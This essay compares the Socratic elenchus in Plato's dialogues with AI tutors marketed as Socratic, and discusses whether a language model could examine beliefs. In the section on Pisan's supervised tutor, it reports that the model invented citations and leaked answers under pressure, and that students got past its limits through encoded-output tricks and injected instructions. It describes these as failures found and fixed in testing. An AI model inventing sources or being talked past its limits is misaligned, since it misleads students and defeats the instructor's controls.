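# Can a Chatbot Practise the Socratic Elenchus? AI Tutors, Questioning and the Limits of Imitated Dialogue

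## What the Socratic elenchus is and how it is supposed to teach

The elenchus is a way of examining people by question and answer. Socrates practises it on nearly everyone he meets in Plato's dialogues, and its name comes from a Greek word for testing or refuting, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) explains. One person, the respondent, states a belief and defends it. The other, the questioner, gets the respondent to agree to further claims and then shows that these claims and the original belief cannot all be true. Each claim the respondent accepts becomes a commitment to defend, revise or give up.

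Socrates lived in Athens from 469 to 399 BCE and left no writings. Most of what philosophers say about his method rests on Plato, who was about twenty-five when Athens executed Socrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* cautions that Plato may have shaped the character to suit his own ends, so the elenchus that scholars analyse is strictly that of Plato's character. This Socrates insists he is no teacher. Athenians of the time pictured a teacher as a pitcher filling students like cups, and Socrates had no knowledge to pass on. Teachers have since borrowed his name for almost any lesson that proceeds by questions. Developers now give it to AI tutors that run on large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce likely continuations. Judging whether such a program could practise his method first requires establishing what Socrates did.

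### A refutation, step by step

Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, finds the same pattern in dialogue after dialogue. The questioner first asks a question whose answer should show whether the respondent has the knowledge he claims, very often one of the form "What is courage?" or "What is piety?". The respondent answers with a belief, p. The questioner then gets him to agree to other claims, q and r, usually one at a time and with little hint of where they lead. Finally, the questioner shows that q and r together entail that p is false. The respondent now holds three beliefs that cannot all be true, written ¬(p ∧ q ∧ r) in logical notation, and has to give up at least one of them.

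Plato's *Laches*, available in English on Perseus, has a good example. Two fathers want advice on their sons' education, including whether the boys should train to fight in armour, and they consult two Athenian generals, Laches and Nicias. Socrates points out that nobody can advise on how to acquire courage without knowing what it is. Laches thinks courage is easy to define, and says that a courageous man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates agrees that such a man is courageous, but asks about soldiers who fight while retreating, as the Scythians do. At Plataea, he adds, the Spartans fell back before the Persian shields, then turned and won the battle. Socrates says he put the question badly. He wanted to know what courageous people have in common, at sea, in illness and in politics as well as in the ranks. As an example of the kind of answer he wants, he defines quickness as the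 power to get a great deal done in a little time.

So Laches tries again, and this time he offers something with the right generality. Courage, he says, is a certain endurance of the soul. The first refutation takes only a few lines:

- p: courage is endurance of the soul.
- q: courage is always something noble.
- r: endurance joined with folly is harmful, and nothing harmful is noble.

If q and r are true, foolish endurance is not courage, so p is too broad. Laches then adopts the narrower belief that courage is wise endurance.

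Socrates asks what this endurance must be wise about. A man who keeps spending money because he knows he will profit endures wisely, but Laches will not call him courageous. He will not call a doctor courageous either for steadily refusing food and drink to a son with inflamed lungs. Socrates then turns to dangerous situations. One soldier holds his ground after calculating that help is coming, that the enemy is weaker and that he has the better position. Laches thinks an opposing soldier who stands up to him is braver. He also thinks that someone who dives into a well without any skill at diving is braver than an expert, but he admits that the unskilled diver is more foolish. He has now agreed that some foolish endurance is courage, that foolish endurance is base and harmful, and that courage is noble. When Socrates asks whether their statement can be right, Laches says he does not think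 so.

Laches could escape the refutation in several ways. He could call the diver reckless instead of courageous. He could say that courage is sometimes harmful, or that a risk can be foolish without being base. Nicias takes the first option a little later in the Perseus text, saying "the acts that you and most people call courageous, I call rash". Socrates also leaves the matter open. Immediately after the refutation, he urges Laches to endure in the search, since endurance might turn out to be courage after all.

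### Saying what you believe, and finding you cannot

In Plato's *Laches*, when Laches says that the unskilled diver is braver, Socrates replies that nobody could say anything else, "provided one thinks so". Laches answers that he does think it. The exchange illustrates the sincerity rule, which requires the respondent to say only what he believes. Gregory Vlastos, whose 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus" set off the modern debate, called it the "say what you believe" requirement. According to *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of that debate, Vlastos thought the rule followed from Socrates' two aims, which were to find out how people ought to live and whether the person in front of him lives that way. A respondent who defends a position for the sake of argument might help with the first aim, but Socrates would learn nothing about his life. Nicias says in the same dialogue that anyone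 who falls into conversation with Socrates ends up giving an account of himself.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because people do not always know what they believe. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells the young orator Polus that Polus himself thinks it worse to do injustice than to suffer it, and Polus denies it. According to Benson, Socrates counts whatever follows from a person's admissions as that person's belief, but will not use such a hidden belief as a premise until he has shown the respondent how it follows and the respondent recognises it as his own. At the other extreme, the teenager Charmides runs out of answers to a question about temperance and offers a definition he has picked up from somebody else, unsure what it means. Benson holds that this is good enough for Socrates, since Charmides thinks he believes it. This suggests that a person can answer sincerely with very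 little understanding.

Socrates says that he does not know the answers. At his trial, he tells the jury that this began when his friend Chaerephon asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the oracle replied that no one was. Socrates, who was "aware of being wise about nothing great or small", set out to refute the oracle by finding someone wiser. He questioned the politicians, the poets and the craftsmen, and all of them thought they knew things they did not. He concluded that he was wiser in not making that mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that readers have long suspected irony, since he professes ignorance and still keeps the upper hand in every discussion. Benson takes him at his word, at least about his motives. On Benson's reading, Socrates hopes to learn from the person he examines if that person is wise, and otherwise to persuade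 him that he isn't.

This persuasion leads to aporia, the state of being at a loss after a refutation. Laches is "truly vexed" that he cannot "express offhand" what he thinks. He feels that he has courage in his mind, but that it slipped away when he tried to say what it is. Socrates expects being at a loss to do him good, because he thinks nobody looks for knowledge they believe they already have.

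The elenchus has a poor teaching record in the Socratic dialogues. Benson counts 34 respondents, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None of the 21 turns out to have that wisdom. Seven come to accept that they are ignorant, and only two of those, Meno and one of his slaves, continue the inquiry afterwards. Laches is not among the seven, because he admits only that he cannot put into words what he knows. Others change the definition, hand over to a friend or walk off. Plato was writing for readers, though, and a reader may learn from an exchange that the respondent abandons.

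### The slave boy's square

The respondent who does best in Plato's *Meno* is one of Meno's slaves, a boy who also has the least reputation to lose. Socrates claims that "there is no teaching, but only recollection", meaning that people who seem to learn are recovering what their souls already hold. When Meno asks for proof, Socrates calls over the boy, who has never studied geometry, and draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet. He then asks him for the side length of a square with twice that area, 8 square feet.

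The boy is confident that doubling a square's area means doubling its side. Socrates asks him whether he really thinks so, and Plato has him say that he does. They draw the square on a 4-foot line, and the boy counts four of the original squares inside it, so its area is 16 when it should be 8. Socrates gets him to see that the line they want must be longer than 2 feet and shorter than 4. The boy proposes 3, but that gives an area of 9. Now he says that he does not know.

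At this point in Plato's text, Socrates stops to tell Meno that the boy still doesn't know the answer but no longer thinks he does. Socrates says the boy is better off at a loss, because he now has a reason to look for the answer. Before, he would cheerfully have told anyone that a square with twice the area needs sides twice as long.

Up to this point the episode is an elenchus, and a cleaner one than the one in the *Laches*, because the boy put forward both wrong lengths, 4 and 3, and his own counting refuted them. Socrates then changes his method. He puts four 2-foot squares together to make a large one of 16 square feet, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals form a tilted square inside. In the Perseids text he asks whether each line cuts its square in half, and the boy says yes. He then asks how many of these halves are in the tilted square and how many are in the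 original square, and the boy answers four and two. The tilted square therefore has twice the area, 8 square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original square. That length is √8, about 2.83 feet. No whole number or fraction equals it, so the boy could never have found it by guessing such numbers.

Socrates tells Meno that every opinion the boy gave was his own. This is hard to accept about the diagonal, because Socrates drew it, asked about it and named it, while the boy mostly said yes and counted. But the boy did do the counting himself, and when he did not follow he said so, and Socrates broke the question into smaller ones. By the end the boy had grounds for his assent that he would not have had if Socrates had simply announced the result. Socrates also admits that the new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will need many more questions, in many forms, before he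 knows the result. Still, the questions Socrates asked were leading ones that already contained the solution.

The elenchus differs from maieutic questioning, which is named after the Greek word for midwifery. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato has Socrates compare himself to a midwife who is past bearing children: he has no wisdom of his own to give birth to, but he can help other people deliver their ideas and then test whether they are sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469—399 B.C.E.)* treats the refuter and the midwife under separate headings. An elenchus starts from a belief that the respondent already holds and can state, and it may end with him giving up that belief, whereas maieutic questioning can start from a half-formed thought and succeeds when he manages to express it.

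The second half of the geometry lesson counts as midwifery only if one accepts recollection, the view that the answer was already in the boy's soul. Otherwise, Socrates planted it. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a better, modern example of the contrast in an interview for Ethics & Education's *With Agnes Callard*. She remembers a teacher in Chicago who would wait until a student had finished and then say "another sentence". Students were sure they had nothing to add, and then they added the best thing they had said. The prompt has no content, so whatever they added must have been their own. Callard admits that she also does the opposite in her own classes, asking questions to get students to say what she already has in mind, which she calls "a kind of ventriloquism".

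### What a contradiction proves

The slave boy in the *Meno* could check his answer against the square in front of him. If he had counted correctly, his answer was wrong and he could not sensibly defend it. Laches had nothing similar to check his answer against, and the elenchus has difficulty reaching the truth in cases like his.

Vlastos defined the elenchus as "a search for moral truth by adversary argument" and thought that Socrates claimed to prove things by it. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Polus whether Socrates's view has not now been proved true. Logically, though, he has shown only that Polus's thesis conflicts with some premises that nobody argued for. Either the thesis or at least one of the premises must be false, but the argument does not show that it is the thesis. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus.

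His solution gives Socrates two background assumptions, and a third claim that follows from them:

- (A) Anyone with a false moral belief always has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.
- (C) Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

C follows because if Socrates had a false moral belief, by A he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, and B rules out that inconsistency. So he has no false moral beliefs. Since Socrates accepts q and r himself, they are true, and p must be the claim to give up. If a respondent tried to save p by abandoning q, Socrates could always find something else in the respondent's beliefs to refute p with. His evidence for A and B would be that he has argued with a great many people, it has always gone this way, and nobody has yet caught him in a contradiction.

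Critics attacked A and B almost at once, and *Socratic Philosophizing* gives their arguments in some detail. Richard Kraut replied that there was no special problem to solve, because every argument starts from premises that nobody has argued for, and Socrates' premises are often more plausible than the thesis they refute. He also thought it would be astonishing for Socrates to believe A, since Socrates has only so many arguments and a stubborn respondent can keep asking for a new one. As for B, a man who sincerely says that he is perplexed about virtue can hardly be sure that his beliefs about it are consistent. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith found a gap in the logic, because A does not require the true beliefs that contradict a false moral belief to be moral beliefs themselves. Socrates' moral beliefs could therefore agree with one another and still include a false one, which contradicts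 only something he believes about, say, medicine. In his reply to Kraut, Vlastos conceded that A has no support outside the *Gorgias*, and he ended up treating it as Plato's own addition.

Benson draws the more radical conclusion that Socrates was never trying to prove p false. On his reading, Socrates requires only that the respondent believe a premise and recognise that he does, and he requires the same of p. Socrates therefore has no reason to trust the premises more than p, or to conclude that p is the belief to drop. He does show that the respondent's beliefs about the subject are inconsistent. Since a person who knows what courage is must at least have consistent beliefs about it, the respondent does not know what it is. Showing this is enough if Socrates' purpose is to test a claim to wisdom.

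Benson's reading seems stronger on the *Laches*, where Socrates argues against Laches' definition and immediately says that it may still be right. The *Gorgias* is harder for Benson to explain, because Socrates talks of proof there. Benson also acknowledges that his reading leaves Socrates with no obvious way of getting the knowledge he says he wants. Some scholars deny that there is one method to explain. O'Connor, reviewing *Does Socrates Have a Method*, a collection of twelve essays, reports that the answer to the title's question is no. In *Plato's Philosopher*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Donald Davidson thought that Plato returned to the elenchus late in life with renewed confidence, after losing faith in grander methods.

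The choice between these readings matters for teaching. If the elenchus proves p false, the proof depends on the questioner's own beliefs, and a questioner with false beliefs will refute true ones. If it shows only inconsistency, a questioner who is wrong about courage, or has no view of it, can still help the respondent, as long as the premises are the respondent's and the logic is sound. The respondent then has to decide which belief to give up.

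Respondents may also gain something from the elenchus when it produces no definition. Sheffield (2025) takes up Socrates' remark at his trial that discussing virtue every day is the greatest good for a human being. She argues that he could not have meant that definitions are the greatest good, since the discussions almost never produce one. She proposes that following the rules of the conversation already involves the virtues under discussion. It takes courage to venture a claim one is unsure of, justice to interpret the other person fairly, and moderation to concede. At the end of the *Theaetetus*, every definition Theaetetus has offered has been refuted, and Socrates tells him that he will be "less harsh and gentler" to his associates because he recognises what he does not know. On this account, a respondent learns by following the rules.

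### Why it takes two

None of this quite explains why a person could not conduct an elenchus alone, when the premises and the conclusion are both their own. In her interview, Callard presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If what people take from a conversation follows from what they already believed, they could have worked it out by themselves. If it does not follow, they had no good reason to accept it.

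Callard argues that people cannot see their own thinking well enough to examine it alone. She borrows an illustration from Kant. Someone who watches a boat go down a river has a series of views in an order set by the boat's movement. Someone who looks at the floor of a room, then the wall, then the ceiling has them in whatever order they happened to look. Similarly, each idea in a train of thought may follow from the last or merely come after it, and the two feel alike to the person thinking. Another person can ask how they got from one idea to the next. Callard agrees with Plato that thinking is the soul's conversation with itself, but adds that the soul tends to agree with whatever it says.

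In *Open Socrates* (2025), Agnes Callard develops a theory of inquiry in which two people divide the work. A thinker aims both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. Voices of VR's *The Socratic Immersive Experience with Agnes Callard* traces this idea to William James, who saw in 1896 that the two aims conflict, because anyone who wants truths must commit to something and risk error, and the surest way to avoid error is to commit to nothing. Callard holds that one person cannot pursue both aims at the same time, but two people can. As Dawn's *Open Socrates* describes it, one offers answers while the other tests them.

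In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Book Review*, Callard remarks that people admit past mistakes without much trouble but find it very hard to admit one they are still making. To say "I believe this, and it is false" is close to nonsense. But a questioner can think the respondent's belief is false while the respondent still holds it, so their conversation can include both the belief and the doubt about it.

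The blog review doubts that any of this needs such an elaborate philosophical solution, with some reason, since people do check their own work. An accountant adds the column again from the bottom, and the slave boy, once the lines were on the ground, could have counted the squares with nobody asking. Callard's case is strongest for questions like the one Laches faced, where there is nothing to count. She also allows that a practised thinker can learn to imagine an interlocutor and ask what Aristotle would object, though the thinker then risks imagining only the answers they would like to hear.

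The extract published as Nautilus' *The Pretense of Political Debate* gives the rule for both parties as "Persuade or be persuaded". Polus thinks he has won because everyone in the room agrees with him. Socrates answers that he needs only Polus as a witness and Polus needs only him, so each must be someone the other could convince. Antigone's *Socrates on the Blessing of Being Refuted* (2022) finds the same attitude in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates considers losing an argument a greater benefit than winning one, since the loser gets rid of a false belief. For the same reason, Callard thinks a good question requires the asker "to actually want to know the answer", and that students can tell when a teacher does not.

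### What each party has to do

Out of Plato's practice and the arguments over it one can draw up a list of conditions. The questioner has to:

- Follow what the respondent means, keep track of what they have accepted or taken back, and check before drawing an inference. Socrates does this with Gorgias, who confirms that he has understood him fairly.
- Argue from the respondent's own commitments, by steps that the respondent can follow. Benson insists on both halves of this, because a valid argument that goes over the respondent's head will not show him anything about himself.
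- Keep pressing when the respondent is annoyed, evasive or merely agreeable.
- Leave the respondent to decide what to give up, and not slip the answer into the question.
- Want to know the answer, and be open to persuasion.

The respondent has to:

- Say only what they believe.
- Understand the argument well enough to see the contradiction as their own and not as a trick.
- Give something up once the contradiction is plain. Callicles, in the *Gorgias*, refuses and then answers just to get the conversation over with.
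- Stay with the question through aporia.

Sheffield thinks that norms of this kind make the activity what it is. On her view, two people who trade short questions and answers without the norms are not having a dialogue, just as a child who plays snakes and ladders with chess pieces is not playing chess. Not everyone would go so far, and the condition most open to dispute is the one about wanting to know. Socrates' cross-examination of Meletus, one of his accusers, at his trial is a test case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example of the elenchus, but Benson says that it only resembles one. The questions are of the right kind and the contradiction is real, but Socrates has no doubt that Meletus is ignorant, expects to learn nothing from him, and is talking for the benefit of the jury.

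## What AI tutors called Socratic actually do

An AI tutor for algebra or programming usually has the answer before the lesson starts. Developers call it Socratic because it gives hints and asks questions instead of giving the solution. A tutor that they have instructed or trained to work this way is an answer-withholding tutor. This behavior goes against the ordinary training of large language models, which teaches them to be helpful assistants and so to solve a homework problem when given one. When a tutor gives away an answer that the student was meant to find, researchers call this answer leakage.

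The easiest way to make a model tutor Socratically is to write an instruction, or system prompt, which the developer places ahead of the conversation and the model processes along with whatever the student types. Developers can also train the model further on examples of good tutoring, or leave it unchanged and use other programs to check each reply before the student sees it. Many tutors combine these methods. One Socratic chatbot from 2024 used an open model trained on a dataset meant to exercise critical thinking, with prompts then tuned for Socratic conversation. Its developers favoured models that run on a student's own computer, to protect privacy and to serve students without a steady internet connection.

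### The learning modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT on 29 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode ran on system instructions written with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. OpenAI instructed the model to encourage active participation, limit how much the student must take in at once, and give supportive feedback. It chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the mode would behave inconsistently between conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

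By late 2026 study mode worked on every ChatGPT plan and with every model. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* tells students to type "@study" to turn it on and delete the word to turn it off. It also warns that the mode sometimes gives a direct answer, in which case the student can ask for hints instead. So the student largely decides how much the tutor withholds. But a university can make the mode compulsory in its own ChatGPT workspace, and parents can schedule "study hours" in which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode. Study hours are part of a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced on 18 August 2026. The company automatically gives this version to anyone it estimates to be under 18.

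Anthropic released its equivalent, Learning mode, on 2 April 2025 as part of a version of Claude for universities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives two examples of the mode's questions: "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" Northeastern University was among the first to adopt it, and its *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* describes the mode as a set of ready-written system prompts that students can edit. In August 2025 Anthropic opened it to all users, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported. They could pick it from a menu of writing styles, which Anthropic has since decided to remove. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that Learning remains available as a "skill", an add-on that users install from a directory and then activate in a conversation,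 so a student who wants Claude to hold back has to find the feature first.

Google added a similar mode, Guided Learning, to its Gemini app in August 2025. Its research on tutoring models is called LearnLM. According to Pisan's summary of that work in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026), the model follows an explicit instruction about teaching method at each turn instead of having one method built in, and expert raters preferred the results to those of strong general models.

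### A supervisor that limits the help

Yusuf Pisan, of the University of Washington Bothell, built a tutor for two undergraduate data structures courses. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse things it should not produce, but a tutor has to withhold something harmless that it could produce at once, from a frustrated student who knows that it could. Pisan calls this "refusal-under-knowledge". He does not trust written instructions alone to achieve it, so in his tutor the model that talks to the student does not decide how much to reveal.

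He first divides help into eight levels:

- H0: encourage the student and add nothing new.
- H1: restate or clarify the problem.
- H2: point to the relevant concept or lecture slide.
- H3: ask a leading question about the next step.
- H4: describe the approach in words, without code.
- H5: work through an example from a different problem.
- H6: give an outline of the program with the key lines blank.
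- H7: show the full working solution.

Each message from a student then goes through several stages:

1. A small model labels the message from a fixed list, for example as a genuine question, an attempt or a demand for the solution.
2. A piece of ordinary code, with no language model in it, sets the highest level allowed. It works from records of what the student has mastered and never reads the student's words, so pleading with it is useless. Weaker students get more help and stronger ones less, to make them struggle productively. A student who pastes in faulty code gets a limit of at least H4. Only an instructor can unlock H7.
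3. Another small model proposes one teaching move, such as asking for a prediction.
4. The main model writes a reply in the instructor's voice, with the limit added to its instructions.
5. A detector, again ordinary code, scans the reply and cuts out solution code in C++. It also decodes disguised text, because students had talked the model into writing out answers in an encoded form.
6. If the turn is risky, a separate judge model compares the draft with the limit, without seeing what the student wrote. It can pass the draft, send it back for rewriting or block it. When the rewritten reply still contains forbidden code, the student gets a stock pointer instead.

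Pisan tested the system on scripted students. One was honestly stuck, one kept demanding the code, one claimed that a teaching assistant had allowed it, and one tried to smuggle in new instructions. In the first run the judge sent back 43% of the replies to honest students, and only 54% of the replies to the others seemed to stay within the limit. The second figure was too low because the model that audited the replies had not received the course materials and counted genuine citations as invented. The true figure was about 77%.

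As Pisan fixed each failure, a subtler one appeared. The tutor stopped giving out code fragments under pressure, but it still named the exact bug, telling a student that she had written "less than or equal" where she needed "less than". Pisan then told it to point to the right area at the lower levels and ask one leading question. He also had to stop it inventing citations. He had told it to ground every claim about the course in course materials, and when its search found nothing relevant, it made up a source. In the last run, the judge sent back none of the replies to honest students, and every reply under pressure stayed within the limit.

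Those are perfect scores on about two dozen turns, and Pisan had repaired the system against scripted turns of the same kind. They show that he removed the failures he found, but how real students will push the system is still unknown. He also accepts that a determined student can paste the problem into another chatbot. He therefore counts refusing too much as a failure, because a student who gives up on the tutor goes back to a chatbot with no limits.

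### Training a model to ask

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, changed the model itself. They worked with Dr. Curious, a question-and-answer platform where Chinese primary-school pupils aged 8 to 12 ask about science. On 10,512 of these pupils' queries, every model they tried gave away core scientific terms in its first reply more than 96% of the time. The models ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and size made no difference. For example, a child who asked why the sky is blue read about Rayleigh scattering straight away.

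The figure is for models that have not been told to hold back. In a smaller test on 30 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked key terms in only 9 conversations when given a Socratic instruction. Wang and colleagues improved on that in two stages.

First, they trained the model to imitate the tutor in example dialogues. To make these, they filtered the children's queries, picked 134 popular science questions, and built 797 dialogues around them. About half of the dialogues came from real conversations on the platform and the rest were synthetic.

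The second stage was reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. For each prompt the model produced eight possible replies. A formula scored them, and the training made replies that scored above the group's average more likely. The formula was

R = α·R_cog + β·R_eng − γ·R_dir

where α, β and γ set how much each part counts. R_cog rewards a reply that demands more thought than the child's question did. Another model rates both on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that runs from remembering to creating, and the score is the difference divided by 5. If the child's question is at level 2 and the reply at level 4, R_cog is 0.4. R_eng, between 0 and 1, rewards features that tended to keep children asking, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. R_dir is the share of the question's key terms that the tutor gives away. If the list has four terms and the reply introduces one of them,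 R_dir is 0.25. Terms the child has already used do not count.

In the test, another model played the child for up to four rounds. A conversation counted as a success if the simulated child stated the target concept and the tutor never used a key term.

| Tutor | Successes out of 30 | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion model, no Socratic training or instruction | 0 | 29 |
| 7-billion model, Socratic instruction only | 9 | 9 |
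| The same, after imitation | 15 | 8 |
| The same, after imitation and reward, with the penalty R_dir | 13 | 7 |
| The same, after imitation and reward, without the penalty | 19 | 4 |
| Another Qwen model, instruction plus a ban on key terms | 12 | 2 |

Oddly, the tutor leaked less when the reward did not penalise leaking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model avoid scientific vocabulary in general, including words that would have served as clues. That may be right, but the difference in leakage was only three conversations. The success rates may also overstate how well the tutor would teach a real child. The model that played the child was presumably trained on many mentions of Rayleigh scattering, so it may reach the concept from hints that would not help a nine-year-old.

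Counting key terms also misses the kind of leak Pisan found late in his testing, where the tutor gives the answer away in other words. More important for the comparison with Socrates, the reward does not depend on what the child thinks. The trained model answers the question about the blue sky by asking whether the sky looks different at sunset, and why that might be. This is a good question, but it would be equally good for a child who thinks the sky reflects the sea and for one who has no idea.

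### Withholding an answer and testing a belief

Suppose a student asks a tutor that withholds answers to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. The tutor asks what she would do first. She adds 4 to both sides and gets 3x = 22. The tutor asks what the 3 in front of the bracket multiplies. She sees that it multiplies the 4 as well, writes 3x − 12 = 18 and finds that x is 10. The tutor had the solution from the start, and its questions led her to it.

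Suppose a student says a lie is wrong only if it hurts someone. The questioner describes a friend who has secretly read her diary and denies it. The student agrees that the denial does not hurt her if she never finds out. The questioner asks whether the lie was still wrong, and she says of course it was. She has said that only hurtful lies are wrong, that this lie did not hurt, and that it was wrong, and she cannot keep all three claims. She could resolve the conflict in several ways, and the questioner does not need to know which is right. She might decide that deceiving people hurts them even if they never learn of it. She might instead say that the wrong was in reading the diary and not in lying about it, or give up her first claim.

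The second conversation is a small elenchus. The first meets one condition of an elenchus very well, because the tutor does not slip the answer into its questions. Pisan's detector and judge enforce that rule more strictly than Socrates did with the slave boy, for whom he drew the diagonal. A tutor that withholds answers also has to resist an annoyed student who presses for them, whereas in an elenchus the questioner presses, as Socrates did when Laches resisted.

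These tutors meet the remaining conditions even less well. A tutor like Pisan's keeps detailed records, covering 136 linked learning goals, but it records what a student can do rather than what she has claimed. The algebra tutor measures her work against the correct solution instead of arguing from her commitments. She has no real choice about what to give up, because x is 10 whatever she decides. The sincerity rule has no purpose here, since a guess is as useful as a conviction for finding her mistake. Only the student is trying to find the value of x.

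A tutor can use Socratic refutation in algebra too. When the algebra student solved 3x = 22 and got 22/3, the tutor could have asked her to put that number back into the original equation. The left side would have come to 10 instead of 18, and she would have refuted her answer with her own arithmetic, much as the slave boy did by counting squares.

An elenchus also doesn't require the questioner to withhold anything. Socrates tells Polus his own view before he refutes him, and the questioner in the diary example could likewise announce at the start that some harmless lies are wrong. The leakage rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a tutor is doing what Socrates did, since a tutor could leak nothing and still examine no belief. For the question about lying, nobody could draw up a list of key terms like the one Wang and colleagues used, because the student and the questioner have not settled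 the answer.

Some of the questions that companies advertise come closer to the elenchus. Anthropic's "What evidence supports your conclusion?" at least starts from something the student has asserted. An elenchus may be under way if the next question uses her evidence to test that conclusion, but not if it leads her to the textbook's conclusion, as in the algebra lesson.

### Whether the name matters

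In *Sokrat med aporetiko in elenktiko* ("Socrates between aporetics and elenctics"), the Slovenian philosopher Boris Vezjak (2025) compares Plato's dialogues with what philosophy teachers now call Socratic dialogue. He thinks that teachers took very little from Socrates except his name. Although much about the historical Socrates is uncertain, Vezjak argues, his conversations refuted people and left them in aporia, and the modern versions do neither. He concludes that they are Socratic only in a figurative sense, and that the name idealises what happens in the classroom.

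Vezjak's main example is neo-Socratic dialogue, a form of group discussion that goes back to the German philosopher Leonard Nelson in the 1920s. Under its rules, participants should draw on their own experience, express themselves clearly and take other people's views seriously. The leader must not steer the discussion or take a position, and should help the group towards genuine agreement. None of the rules calls for refutation. Vezjak adds that modern teaching aims at sound judgements and has no place for aporia, which he insists the questioner must share. When Meno compares him to a fish that numbs whoever touches it, Socrates accepts the comparison only if the fish is numb too.

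Vezjak suspects that refutation would be unproductive in schools anyway. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates warns that young people who get their first taste of argument treat it as a game and tear at everyone near them like puppies. Matthew Lipman, who developed philosophy lessons for children in the United States, argued that Plato was condemning contests in clever debate, not philosophy for the young.

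Vezjak writes about human teachers, but his argument applies with more force to answer-withholding tutors. Nelson's discussion leader at least leaves the outcome to the group, while the algebra tutor steers towards 10. But Vezjak makes the contrast too sharp. He writes that Socrates' respondents always admit their error, but Benson's count shows that most never do. He also cites another Slovenian philosopher, Marjan Šimenc, who observes that Socrates often does most of the arguing while his partner agrees. Nelson leaves the arguing to the participants, so in this respect his version demands more of them than Plato's.

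One could reply to Vezjak that a method can be useful whatever people call it, and he partly grants this. He accepts that "Socratic dialogue", though greatly simplified, can satisfy anyone who wants only a basic pattern of questions that gets pupils to think. There may even be good reason to leave out part of the original method. Šimenc (2025), in *Socratic Method, the Violence of Questioning and Self-Knowledge in Teaching Philosophy*, finds that Socratic questioning can do violence to students and provoke resistance, although it can help them explore their experience if the teacher accepts them.

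The reply works well for the algebra student. If the questions help her understand brackets, it doesn't matter whether Socrates would have recognised the method. But the reply has a weakness, which Šimenc raised in an earlier book by asking whether school dialogue that is not Socratic can produce the results people expect from Socratic dialogue. Those results include discovering that one's own beliefs conflict, which an algebra lesson can succeed without. A school that buys a "Socratic" tutor may get a very good algebra tutor. If it also wants pupils to examine their beliefs, it will have to look for that separately, because neither a leakage rate nor an algebra test measures it.

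## The view that a machine can conduct an elenchus

Some philosophers think a large language model would do well as a tutor that examines beliefs instead of withholding answers, which developers could build. They argue that the respondent in an elenchus has to take little on trust from the questioner. The premises are claims the respondent has accepted, and she can see for herself that they conflict. The sincerity rule binds her rather than the questioner, because the refutation does not depend on anything the questioner asserts. A student whose beliefs about lying conflict has a problem whether a philosopher, a chatbot or a line in a novel made her notice it. So it seems not to matter what the questioner thinks, or whether it has a mind.

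This argument depends on Benson's reading of the elenchus as a test of consistency. On Vlastos's reading, the machine's own moral beliefs would also have to be consistent, which is a demanding requirement.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, support the last step of the argument by distinguishing two ways of learning from other people. When Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she relies on him, she learns by deference. When he points at the window and she looks for herself, she learns by inspiration, which makes few demands on the person who inspires. For example, Rahij has a running joke that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake, although Rahij knew nothing about it and was not being serious. She could have learned the same thing from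 a text-to-speech program producing gibberish, if she had misheard it as the joke.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, uses a standard classroom puzzle to reach a similar conclusion. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at your watch justifies a belief about the time. You look at your watch at noon and it shows noon, but only because it is broken and happens to have stopped at twelve. Most people conclude that you do not know the time, so they have to change their account of knowledge. Koralus argues that the new view is their own, whether the question came from Bertrand Russell, an AI system or no particular source.

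The joke and the watch show that a question can teach someone even when nobody sincere is behind it. But each is a single question, and Rahij's joke presumably taught nobody anything on every other occasion. An elenchus needs a series of questions that each pick out something the respondent believes and together produce a conflict. Luck will not produce such a series, so the questioner has to be good at finding contradictions, whatever else it lacks.

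### Commitments, denials and tensions

Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, set out rules for a program that conducts an elenchus. He took the idea partly from *obligationes*, a medieval exercise in logic in which an opponent put forward a proposition and the respondent had to defend it consistently. Allen changed one rule so that the respondent, a person, chooses what to defend, and the opponent, a large language model, only tests it. He tells the model that the point is to examine what the respondent actually believes, which restates the sincerity rule.

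The respondent's position has two parts, written [C : D]. C contains the commitments, and D contains the denials, which are claims that the respondent rejects. A claim that the respondent has not taken a view on belongs to neither. When the model finds that part of the position does not hold together, it proposes a tension. Allen writes this as Γ |∼ Δ, where Γ stands for some of the commitments and Δ for some of the denials. It means that nobody can reasonably assert everything in Γ while denying everything in Δ. There are three forms:

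- Commitments clash with each other, as when someone asserts that a figure is a square and that it has five sides.
- Denials clash with each other, as when someone denies that a whole number is even and also denies that it is odd.
- Commitments clash with denials, as when someone asserts that it is raining and denies that the streets are wet.

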